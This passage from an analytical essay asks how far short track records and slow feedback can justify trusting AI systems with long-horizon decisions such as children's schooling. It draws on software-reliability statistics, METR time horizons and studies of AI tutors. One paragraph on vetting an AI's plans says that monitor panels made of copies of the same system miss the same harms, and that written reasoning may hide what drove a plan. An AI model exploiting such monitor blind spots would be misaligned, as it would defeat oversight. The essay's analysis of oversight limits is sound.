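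A commenter on the post thought that Wentworth had misdescribed one of the familiar dangers, a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and wrote that the real problem is irreversible catastrophe. Repeated attempts will probably find a solution eventually if there is one, but not necessarily within a fixed number of attempts. A sudden jump leaves no attempts at all. Slow progress allows more, but there is still a deadline, and each new generation of AI changes the problem that people are trying to solve.

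Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 10 per cent chance of solving it for good and a 2 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss, and otherwise people try again. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the solution comes first is 10/12, or 83 per cent. After three attempts, there is a 27 per cent chance of a solution, a 5 per cent chance of a loss and a 68 per cent chance that people are still trying. Extra attempts raise the chance of both a solution and a loss, so it helps most to make each attempt safer, for instance by exposing fewer people.

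Another commenter objected that Wentworth treats iteration as either working or failing, when it works to different degrees. That seems right for slow harms. A district that gets a rough early indicator or one more comparison group is better off, even if it still can't test everything. Wentworth replied that ordinary business will fix whatever is easy to fix anyway, so extra effort of the same kind adds little. Companies do respond to problems that customers notice within weeks, but customers didn't know their children had lost IQ points, so they never complained.

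A third commenter argued that societies already correct bad organisations by letting them fail. A company that serves people badly loses customers, and its employees move to better companies. This also depends on people being able to tell who is serving them badly, which was hard with leaded petrol because the lead reached both drivers and pedestrians, whichever brand the drivers bought.

### Is adoption slow enough?

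The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that after a capable system is invented, companies still have to build products around it, and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through most important work at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Society would then have time to notice problems and adapt.

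If they are right, exposure grows much less than in the chatbot tutor example. Use that grows by 10 per cent a year is only 2.6 times as large after a ten-year delay. But the speed at which a practice spreads matters only relative to how slowly its harm appears. Leaded petrol took over a decade to dominate the American market, which is slow by the standards of software, yet it did so about forty years before there was convincing evidence of its effect on IQ.

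Different uses of AI also spread at different speeds. A hospital may take years to approve a diagnostic system, while a fourteen-year-old can start using a chatbot the same day they hear of it. The argument from slow adoption is therefore stronger for organisations than for individuals. Slow adoption also helps only if somebody uses the extra time. The United States had plenty of time to study lead, but it relied on the manufacturers' research for forty years.

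Paz (2025) is more pessimistic about AI, arguing in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that its worst effects may come late and set institutions on a path that small corrections can't reverse. This short working paper argues mainly from general features of complex systems, so it adds a reason for concern but little evidence about how often this would happen.

### Ways to buy more rounds

A government can slow adoption deliberately rather than rely on it being slow. Suppose a million children start school every year, and it takes ten years to find out whether a reading programme helps or harms them. The government could give the programme to everyone at once or to 1 per cent of each year's children.

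| | If the programme helps | If it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | Nobody misses out | 10 million children harmed before the first result |
| 1 per cent for ten years | 9.9 million children miss out | 100,000 children harmed before the first result |

A second stage at 10 per cent would give another round, but if the programme works, another 9 million children would miss it.

Whether to wait depends on the odds and on how bad the harm would be. Suppose the programme has an 80 per cent chance of helping each child and a 20 per cent chance of harming each child. The benefit is four times as likely as the harm, so on average waiting is better only if the harm to each child would be more than four times as large as the benefit. If the government would need another ten years to withdraw a harmful programme, a mistake would harm twice as many children, and waiting would be better once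 the harm to each child was more than twice the benefit. Collingridge's point about dependence therefore matters even to someone who is fairly optimistic about the programme.

Waiting for long-term evidence can itself cause harm, which is easy to overlook in the histories of DES and leaded petrol because people tell them for their bad endings. DES had no benefit to lose, and other countries were already using alcohol blends to stop engine knock, although these cost more. Polio was different. The United States reported nearly 58,000 cases in 1952. In 1955, officials approved Jonas Salk's vaccine less than a year after children in a huge trial had received their last injections, and within a decade cases had fallen by more than 90 per cent. Waiting twenty years for complete evidence on the vaccine's long-term safety would have left many children paralysed.

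Regional variation can make waiting less harmful, because some places go ahead while others hold back, which provides a comparison. Shanghai's pilot gave China a useful result in a year. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, Japan regulated leaded petrol before anyone else and Britain lagged behind, so other countries had examples to study. Comparisons work less well when effects cross borders, or when regions differ so much that people can explain away the result, as French doctors did. AI companies can release the same product almost everywhere on the same day, so regional variation in releases would often have to be deliberate.

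A sunset clause makes a law or permission expire unless someone renews it. With a five-year clause, a thirteen-year school programme would come up for renewal twice before its first pupils finished. Legislators would have to rely on early indicators or renew it out of habit. The clause would be more useful if renewal required a follow-up study. If the 1926 approval of leaded petrol had been set to expire unless the government carried out the research its committee wanted, the manufacturers would also have had a reason to want that research.

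AI companies themselves have recently discussed slowing down. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the call for pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Amodei wrote that AI systems across the industry are starting to contribute to their own improvement. That is a reason to slow the development of more powerful systems, but it is separate from the shortage of twenty-year results, and none of his three steps involves waiting for those results.

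The evaluators would still follow Cox's advice to separate those who act from those who judge, and they could catch problems that appear within weeks or months. But if a harm takes ten years to appear, a one-year pause in development covers only a tenth of one feedback cycle, and existing systems would keep gaining users during that year. Slower development would help more, because if companies replaced their systems less often, a study of how a tutor affects its pupils would be more likely to finish while schools still used that tutor.

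## How much trust can a short record support?

Suppose long studies finish and show that all three reading programmes designed by an AI system turned out well. The district must then decide whether to use the system's fourth. The three successes give it only limited reason to do so, because a system whose programmes fail half the time would still have a one in eight chance of the same record.

### What a clean record rules out

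If each programme fails with probability q, whatever happens to the others, the chance of N successes in a row is (1 − q)^N. The higher q is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians usually stop taking a value of q seriously once it would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The limit is where

(1 − q)^N = 0.05, which gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

This is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence.

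| Successes, with no failures (N) | Upper bound on failure rate | Rule of three (3/N) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

The "rule of three" in the last column is a shortcut that works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small q, the logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q. It's no use for three results, but it's accurate enough for about thirty or more.

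A bound of 63 per cent means that three successes are too few to rule out a failure rate that high, not that the system probably fails that often. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one programme in ten fails, the district would need 29 successes and no failures, which would take 377 years if the programmes ran one after another.

### How much depends on the starting belief

The bound uses nothing but the record, and the district usually knows something else about the system. Bayesian statistics combines the two. A convenient way to express the starting belief, or prior, is as an imaginary record of f failures and s successes. After N real successes and no real failures, the chance that the next programme fails is

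f / (f + s + N)

Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record is equivalent to assuming beforehand that every failure rate is equally likely. After N successes and no failures, the chance that the next programme succeeds is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 80 per cent after three successes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used this result to ask how far engineers can trust a way of building software that has always worked.

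The table compares that agnostic with two people who start from stronger beliefs.

| Real successes | Optimist (1 failure, 99 successes) | Agnostic (1 and 1) | Sceptic (9 failures, 1 success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 1% | 20% | 69% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 3% | 23% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3% |

The three people nearly agree after 300 results, but after only three results the optimist has barely changed their view and the sceptic still expects failure. Someone who takes Rossi's iron law of social programmes seriously might well start with the sceptic's expectations, so the district can't settle the disagreement by pointing to the record.

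Littlewood and Strigini also worked out a version for a program that runs continuously. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer started out knowing nothing about its reliability, the chance that it lasts another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. An AI tutor that had run for five years without failing would have a one in five chance of lasting another twenty. Those five years count only if any harm would already have shown.

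Strong confidence after a short test has to come mostly from prior belief. In one example, an engineer watches a program for a thousand hours, about six weeks, and wants even odds that it will run for a million hours, about 114 years. She can have those odds only if she gave it a 46 per cent chance of doing so before the test.

### Failures too rare to test for

These limits first troubled engineers who needed extremely reliable software. A common requirement for critical systems on airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. Aviation guidance at the time set no such number for software errors, because no available method could establish one with enough confidence. It relied on good engineering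 practice instead.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testers would expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, did similar calculations of testing time for driverless cars. They compared a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, with American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

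| What the test should achieve | Time needed |
|---|---|
| See one failure of the flight system, testing one copy | 1,141,550 years |
| The same, testing 10,000 copies | 114 years |
| Show that driverless cars kill no more often than people do, if nobody dies in the test (275 million miles) | 12.5 years |
| Measure their death rate to within 20 per cent (8.8 billion miles) | 400 years |
| Show that they kill 20 per cent less often, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it (11 billion miles) | 500 years |
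| Show that they crash no more often than people do, if there are no crashes (1.6 million miles) | 1 month |

The figure of 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three, which here divides 3 by human drivers' death rate per mile. The same test for crashes takes only a month because crashes are much more common than deaths.

The district's main difficulty is delay, since it isn't asking for one failure in a billion hours. Testing more copies at once can shorten the wait for a rare event. Ten thousand cars would cut the 12.5-year wait to about six and a half weeks, but ten thousand schools would still have to wait thirteen years. A harm that is both rare and late is even harder to detect. If a tutor caused a breakdown in one pupil in 10,000, researchers would have to follow about 30,000 pupils into adulthood for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, and then distinguish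 it from breakdowns that would have happened anyway.

Repairing a system as faults appear doesn't get around this. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule that out except to run the repaired program for a long time. Part of the record therefore describes the old version. The pupils' results, too, will probably describe an AI system that its maker has already replaced. Using them to judge the new system requires some measure of how similar it is to the old one, and Littlewood and Strigini found that no convincing measure existed for ordinary software.

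### Why copies don't make a long record

An AI system can run reading programmes in a thousand districts at once, but the results after thirteen years would not amount to a thousand independent tests. The programmes would all rest on the same beliefs about how children learn, and if one of those beliefs is wrong, they may all fail together. A thousand unrelated programming problems would provide nearly a thousand separate tests, even if copies of one model solved them all, because each problem tests something different.

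If the thousand successes were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3 per cent. If the programmes could only succeed or fail together, the thousand successes would count as one, and the bound would be 95 per cent. The right figure is somewhere in between and depends on how much the possible failures have in common, which we can't tell from the successes alone.

Engineers once hoped to avoid shared errors by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. Suppose each of three versions makes a mistake once in a million runs. Two or more will be wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion if the mistakes are independent, but if the mistakes always coincide, the majority will be wrong once in a million runs, as often as a single version.

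Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still found clear evidence that diversity can be expected to bring some gain over a single version. The district could ask three companies' models for advice instead of one, but the models have probably learned from many of the same books and studies, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks.

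Shared errors can also stay hidden through a very long test. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures, even though they would be hundreds of times more common than if the versions failed independently.

### What else could justify an optimistic start?

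Engineers trust a new bridge before anyone has driven over it because a well-tested theory predicts how much it can carry, and they design it to carry more than it will need to. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this works less well for software because a bridge that holds a hundred tonnes will also hold ninety, but a program that has handled many inputs correctly can still fail on the next because of an unusual combination of conditions. Mathematical proofs help, but they apply to a description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

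For a reading programme, the district would have to understand both the AI system and the children. Even knowing exactly what the system is trying to do wouldn't show that its theory of reading is right. The Smiths also had an explanation of how DES was supposed to work. How much to trust an explanation depends roughly on how well it has predicted other cases, and theories of childhood have predicted far fewer cases than theories of bridges have.

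Inspecting the system's reasoning is more practical. Suppose 30 per cent of its plans are harmful, and a panel of teachers rejects 60 per cent of the harmful ones while approving all the good ones. About 15 per cent of the approved plans will be harmful. A second panel that rejects 60 per cent of the harmful plans the first one approved would reduce this to about 6 per cent, but a panel that misses the same plans as the first would leave it at 15. Panels made up of copies of the system that wrote the plans are likely to miss the same ones. The written reasoning may also leave out what led the system to its plan.

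The ability to reverse a decision doesn't make failure less likely, but it reduces what failure costs. If a programme fails with probability q, it's worth trying when

gain if it works ÷ loss if it fails > q / (1 − q)

On the most pessimistic reading of three successes, a q of 63 per cent, the gain has to be at least 1.7 times the loss. After thirty successes, a gain a tenth as large as the loss is nearly enough. A short record can therefore justify new storybooks, which a teacher can soon stop using, but overhauling primary school requires a much longer one. The loss also has to include any harm that stopping can't undo, as with DES.

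British nuclear guidelines took a similar approach to software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, they never let anyone assume that a safety-critical program had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing when needed. A plant that needed a lower chance of failure had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. In a school, the separate safeguard might be a teacher who hears every child read each week and can depart from the plan.

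Several of these grounds together justify more trust than one alone. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that an engineer should place more trust in a program that has passed a long test without failure if it also came from a successful development process, but not dramatically more.

### Sixteen hours and twenty years

A district might also trust a system because it has succeeded at shorter tasks of the same kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known evidence, METR's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. METR times skilled people on each task to measure its length, and runs each system on it about eight times. It then fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes.

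A forecaster would be careless to conclude from METR's time horizons that AI will be ready to plan a child's upbringing in four and a half years. METR gave 16 hours as the minimum horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, and the horizon has recently doubled about every four months. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, or 11,000 times as long, so at that rate the horizon would reach it after between 13 and 14 doublings, or about four and a half years.

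This is a mistake because METR's hours measure working time, while the twenty years are spent waiting for results. If a person can write a reading curriculum in 300 hours, an AI system with a 300-hour horizon might write one that looks just as good when finished, but that wouldn't show how the pupils will turn out. Even a horizon of 40,000 hours, about twenty years of full-time work, wouldn't mean that anyone had checked a result after twenty years.

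METR's newest results do extend to longer and less tidy work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence on abilities that matter for AI research and describe those abilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is also a reason not to leave the inspection of plans to AI. Choosing a curriculum takes similar judgement, but its results take years to appear, whereas METR's staff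 could inspect the finished evaluations.

Even within software, doublings are an unreliable guide. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Christiano's habit of counting horizons in powers of ten therefore calls for caution. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's own data that AI manages much shorter tasks in those companies' everyday work than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors in the human completion times could also move the estimated horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour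 horizon could then be as short as 7 hours or as long as 37, a very small difference compared with twenty years.

A record of plans whose results took a year to arrive would be more useful to the district than a record of short tasks. If a system had made fifty independent plans of this kind and all had worked, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate for such plans would be about 6 per cent. The district would still have to ask whether that success carries over to thirteen years, but it would be extrapolating from results that were also delayed.

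### Human experts have short records too

A school superintendent sees only two or three results that take years to appear in her career, but people still trust her with the curriculum. It may seem unfair to require AI to have a track record that no human has.

Three successes leave the superintendent with the same upper bound of 63 per cent as the AI system, and her experience is just as far from meeting the conditions for reliable intuition about adult outcomes. A short record is therefore no reason to prefer her to the AI system, though it may be a reason to trust both of them less. Patients' trust in the doctors who prescribed DES, for example, was misplaced.

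But parents have evidence about the superintendent beyond her own results. People with much the same knowledge and motives have run schools for generations, and parents know roughly how badly such people go wrong. They can base their initial expectations of her on those many real cases, as long as she does roughly what her predecessors did. An AI system has learned from what those people wrote, but it may make mistakes that none of them would have made. It can still rely on their record in one way, by recommending a programme that several generations of pupils have already been through.

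The comparison also fails when one system advises everyone. Suppose 10,000 superintendents each choose a programme independently, with a 20 per cent chance of choosing a harmful one. Between 1,850 and 2,150 districts will almost certainly be harmed. If they all follow one AI system with the same error rate, there is an 80 per cent chance that no district is harmed and a 20 per cent chance that all of them are. The expected number of harmed districts is 2,000 either way. But when superintendents choose independently, about 8,000 districts have a working programme that the others can copy. If everyone follows the same system and it is wrong, a whole generation may read badly before anyone has a better example to copy.

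Real superintendents aren't independent, since they buy the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. Once somebody finds a mistake, it is also easier to correct in an AI system, because a company can fix every copy at once, while somebody would have to persuade 2,000 superintendents one by one. And if the system's chance of error were 5 per cent, the average number of districts harmed would fall to 500. A government might reasonably accept a one in twenty chance of harming all 10,000 in exchange for that lower average. But it would first need to know that the chance was 5 per cent and not 20, and three successes are little evidence of this, because they are only 1.7 times as likely from the better system as from the worse one.

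## What can be learned about AI and children before the children grow up?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nobody has yet spent a whole childhood with a chatbot. A child who was six that month is now about ten. Parents, schools and companies can't wait until that child is thirty to decide how children should use AI tutors, companions and talking toys, so they have to rely on what researchers can measure sooner.

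### When each result could arrive

Denton and colleagues sort the possible long-run effects of AI on its users into four areas: thinking, relationships, emotions, and people's sense of who they are and what they can do for themselves. Children may be at more risk than adults because they are still developing the judgement to know when to rely on AI, and heavy use might weaken that judgement.

The table shows when researchers could first observe some adult outcomes, and how many rounds of feedback would be possible by 2050 if everyone acted on each result immediately. The ages are rough choices.

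| Outcome | Age when measured | Result for a child aged 13 in 2026 | Rounds by 2050 | Result for a child aged 5 in 2026 | Rounds by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams at the end of school | 18 | 2031 | 4 | 2039 | 1 |
| Skill at work, mental health | 25 | 2038 | 2 | 2046 | 1 |
| Lasting relationships, living independently | 30 | 2043 | 1 | 2051 | 0 |

Because a new cohort starts school every year, there seems to be more evidence to learn from than there is. The twelve cohorts that start at age five between 2026 and 2037 will all finish by 2050, but the first won't finish until 2039. All twelve will have started before anyone knows how it turned out. Its results could still improve the later school years of the others. Children who start in 2037 will be seven when those results arrive, with eleven years of school left.

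### Practice with AI, exams without it

The best-known experiment with school pupils lasted six hours. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey. According to The Hechinger Report, in autumn 2023 teachers of grades nine to eleven went over a maths topic, each class practised it in one of three randomly assigned ways, and everyone then took a test without AI. The classes did this four times, in 90-minute sessions on different topics.

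| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Test score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| A standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| A chatbot with instructions designed to protect learning | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with the standard chatbot relied on it too much. A school that judged it by their practice scores would have seen a large gain, even though they did worse in the test than pupils without it. The version with safeguards mostly avoided this loss, but Knowledge at Wharton notes that its users did no better in the test than pupils who had only textbooks and notes. Since the test came straight after practice, the experiment can't show whether pupils would have learned to use the chatbot better over time or fallen further behind.

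*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) is a much longer study, using up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. Almost none of the pupils used AI in 2022, and about 80 per cent did by June 2025. Because pupils started at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each pupil's marks after they began using AI with the change over the same months among pupils who never used it.

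Six months after pupils began using AI, their homework scores were 18 per cent higher and the average assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64. Their scores in monthly exams, which they took without AI, were 20 per cent lower. Scores fell by 24 per cent in the high school entrance exam and 18 per cent in the college entrance exam, but only among pupils who had used AI for about two years.

The two-year delay probably comes from what the exams cover rather than from the harm developing slowly. An entrance exam tests several years of lessons, so a pupil who started using AI in January has missed out on only the last few months of them. The monthly exams showed signs of harm within half a year, while homework scores gave the opposite impression.

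Few people noticed the warning. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* explains that most teachers saw a pupil in only one subject, where a 20 per cent drop isn't unusual. The county's average didn't fall by 10 per cent until June 2025, because most users had started recently. By the time the harm was visible, most of the people affected were newcomers, as in the example of the chatbot tutor whose use doubled every year.

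The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and a pupil who is losing interest in school might start using AI and stop studying at the same time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such large falls almost never happen among pupils who aren't using AI. Only five of those pupils had one. Pupils also reported their own starting dates after the fact, although teachers had told them to check when they had registered.

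The entrance exam results are less certain, because the researchers had only one or two exam results for each pupil. On average, users scored just 5 to 7 per cent lower than non-users. The larger figures come from pupils who had started using AI by mid-2023, when its use was still rare.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. A 20 per cent fall in the monthly average is 1.4 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 when measured against the spread of marks within a single subject. Even 0.7 is more than twice the average benefit of human tutoring (about 0.3). I would be surprised by an effect that large from almost anything a school does, so the result needs to be replicated.

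The loss also depended on how pupils used AI. About 81 per cent of users finished their homework so quickly that they had probably let the AI do it, and they account for most of the loss. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam marks. The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to 16 per cent by June 2025, so pupils or teachers may be adapting. If so, results from the earliest users will overstate the harm to later ones.

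### A tutor that pupils rarely asked

Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, is designed to prevent this kind of outsourcing by asking guiding questions and withholding answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it over two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, in what they believe is the largest and longest experiment with an AI tutor in public schools. They randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school. Pupils in those grades who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial sessions, while the other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and software.

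The programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier studies would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo. But the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in 17 per cent of exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages, 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

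So the longest experiment shows little about what an AI tutor does to children who talk to it a lot. Khan Academy has also since redesigned the product so that Khanmigo joins in automatically, and any results from these pupils as adults will apply to the old version.

Several shorter trials had more favourable results. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on 165 British pupils who got maths help by text chat, either from a human tutor or from an AI whose messages a human tutor checked first. They solved 66.2 per cent of new problems after help from the supervised AI and 60.7 per cent after help from a human alone. A six-week trial in Nigeria involved 800 secondary pupils and tested after-school English classes in which teachers guided pupils through conversations with Microsoft's chatbot. *Generative AI Now Proven to Advance Learning Outcomes in Nigeria*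 (Vota, 2025) reports that pupils in the classes did better than the comparison group, including in ordinary school exams.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit even from ordinary chatbots. American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. When all of them were tested without AI, those who had used it scored higher the same day and slightly higher a week later. The gain lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor, but faded for those who had it write for them.

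Few studies of AI in education can yet show cause and effect. According to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), a Stanford collection of 1,686 papers contains only 52 that can, and only 10 of those involve American school pupils or teachers. A review in March included only 20 causal studies, so the number is growing quickly.

### From exam scores to adult lives

These studies measured what pupils and students knew minutes, months or at most a couple of years later, so any claim about their skills at thirty is an inference from those results.

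The gap might close once pupils leave school and need the knowledge, or it might widen because later lessons build on earlier ones. Guessing is risky, because in Project STAR the benefits of a good kindergarten classroom faded from test scores and then reappeared in adult earnings.

It is also unclear how much exam scores earned without AI will matter for adults who work with AI every day. The known relation between exam scores and earnings was measured in people who grew up and worked without AI. Bastani and colleagues point out that AI makes mistakes its users must be able to catch. That is a good reason to expect unaided knowledge to stay useful, but it doesn't show how much people will need.

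An entrance exam further complicates this because it allocates a limited number of places. A pupil whose score falls by 18 per cent may miss a place at a good college and earn less for life. If every pupil's score fell by 18 per cent, the same pupils would get the places, but every pupil would know less.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Research on loneliness and emotional dependence covers even shorter periods, and much of it concerns adults. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

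People who talked to the chatbot for longer tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers didn't control how long anyone talked, so the reason may be that lonely people talk more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier studies that lasted three, five and twelve weeks, the longest of which followed new users of the companion app Replika through surveys and interviews.

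Twelve weeks is about 2 per cent of the time between a child's thirteenth and twenty-fifth birthdays. Adults are also a poor guide to children, because today's adults learned to make friends before they had chatbots. A four-year-old with a talking toy might never learn to put up with a difficult playmate, or might get better at it by practising on the toy. We can't tell which is more likely from four weeks of data on adults, and the four-year-old won't turn 25 until 2047.

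### Twenty years of social media

Social media is the closest comparison in which the children have already grown up. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006, so its first 13-year-olds are now about 33. Those who were 13 in 2012, when smartphones were spreading quickly among teenagers, are about 27. Researchers have about twenty years of data and still disagree about how much harm social media did.

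The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that phones did young people a great deal of harm. Depression and anxiety rose among teenagers in the United States and several other countries from the early 2010s, especially among girls, as phones replaced much of the time teenagers had spent together in person.

Other psychologists think the evidence is much weaker. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Differences in technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Candice Odgers has argued that even such small links may exist partly because teenagers who already have problems use social media more or differently.

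Haidt's side replies that averaging over all screen use and all teenagers hides a larger effect of social media on girls. It also argues that comparing individuals misses harm to a whole group. A girl who stays off Instagram while all her friends are on it may be lonely too. If users and non-users both become unhappier, they will look much the same in a comparison. This argument is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test with ordinary surveys.

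Some of the best evidence came about by accident, because Facebook opened to one American college after another from 2004 before it opened to everyone. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students at colleges that got Facebook earlier and later, and found that access to it worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Those students used a much simpler Facebook in the mid-2000s, so the study doesn't settle the argument about 13-year-olds with smartphones. It does show how much researchers can learn from a staggered start, but nobody arranged one for younger teenagers.

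In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) call for researchers to follow users over time instead of only checking a chatbot's answers. Every post in a social media feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole narrows what someone sees. Similarly, a chatbot might reassure someone after each quarrel that the other person was to blame, and no single answer would look harmful to a reviewer. Li, Jiang and Liu call the tendency to overlook such harms "trajectory neglect".

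They also stress that people differ. In one study they cite, social media use was associated with better moods for some adolescents, worse moods for others and no change for the rest. An average effect near zero can therefore hide harm to some adolescents. They don't assume that chatbots will have the same effects as social media. They hypothesize that a chatbot's influence could be stronger because it can write each reply for one person and draw on what that person said last week.

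### Getting more from each cohort

A government could introduce an AI tutor to schools in random order, doing deliberately what Facebook did by accident. The main difficulty is that pupils already use AI at home. Strömberg and colleagues cite a survey in which 84 per cent of older American secondary pupils said they had used it for schoolwork in 2025. Another difficulty is that many pupils who get access do not use it. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports a study in which 40 to 47 per cent of pupils left to work alone never opened the AI platform.

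Both problems shrink the difference between the groups:

observed difference = effect on users × (share of users in one group − share of users in the other)

A trial needs the fewest pupils when everyone in one group uses AI and nobody in the other does. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap in use between the groups. If 55 per cent of one group use the tutor and nobody in the other does, the trial needs about 3.3 times the minimum. If 95 per cent of one group use AI and 80 per cent of the other do, it needs about 44 times the minimum.

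For teenagers, then, it may already be too late for a good comparison between AI and no AI, but schools can still compare different ways of using it. They could randomly vary whether an AI tutor withholds answers, whether it starts conversations, and whether pupils can use it at home. Half the pupils would have each feature, so one cohort would be enough to test all three, even with eight versions of the tutor. Teachers can run some trials themselves, as they did with an AI tutor for biology, chemistry and physics in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026).

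A trial designed to measure short-term effects can be useless for measuring long-term ones. The British trial of supervised AI tutoring chose between AI and human help afresh for each session, so the same pupil could get both. This is an efficient way to compare sessions, but it leaves no separate groups of pupils to compare as adults. The researchers accept that measuring longer-term effects will need another approach.

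Matching study records with tax and health records would make long follow-ups much cheaper. In the Tennessee study, the grades chosen to use Khanmigo stayed the same while pupils moved up, so some pupils had it for two years, some for one and some not at all. The researchers know which pupils are in each group. If somebody keeps that list and has permission to match it, researchers could use it to get results in the 2030s and 2040s.

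One trial would probably be too small, though. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an adult effect of 0.03 standard deviations requires about 17,400 people in each group, and more after allowing for the similarity of classmates. That is about thirteen trials the size of the Tennessee trial, which involved 2,708 pupils. Districts would have to agree early on what to record. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, suggest starting with a worry that teachers and families share, such as relying too much on a chatbot, and turning it into behaviour that an observer can count, such as accepting its answers without checking them.

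Comparison groups are also disappearing. About 20 per cent of the Chinese pupils still hadn't used AI by June 2025, and they resembled the users in background and earlier marks. Once only 2 per cent are left, they will probably be much less typical. Companies can speed up this loss. According to Meltzer's *AI tools might help teachers. Students?*, Google said in November 2026 that school districts that ban AI won't be able to use Google Search. If districts drop their bans as a result, researchers will lose some of the few places where pupils learn without AI at school.

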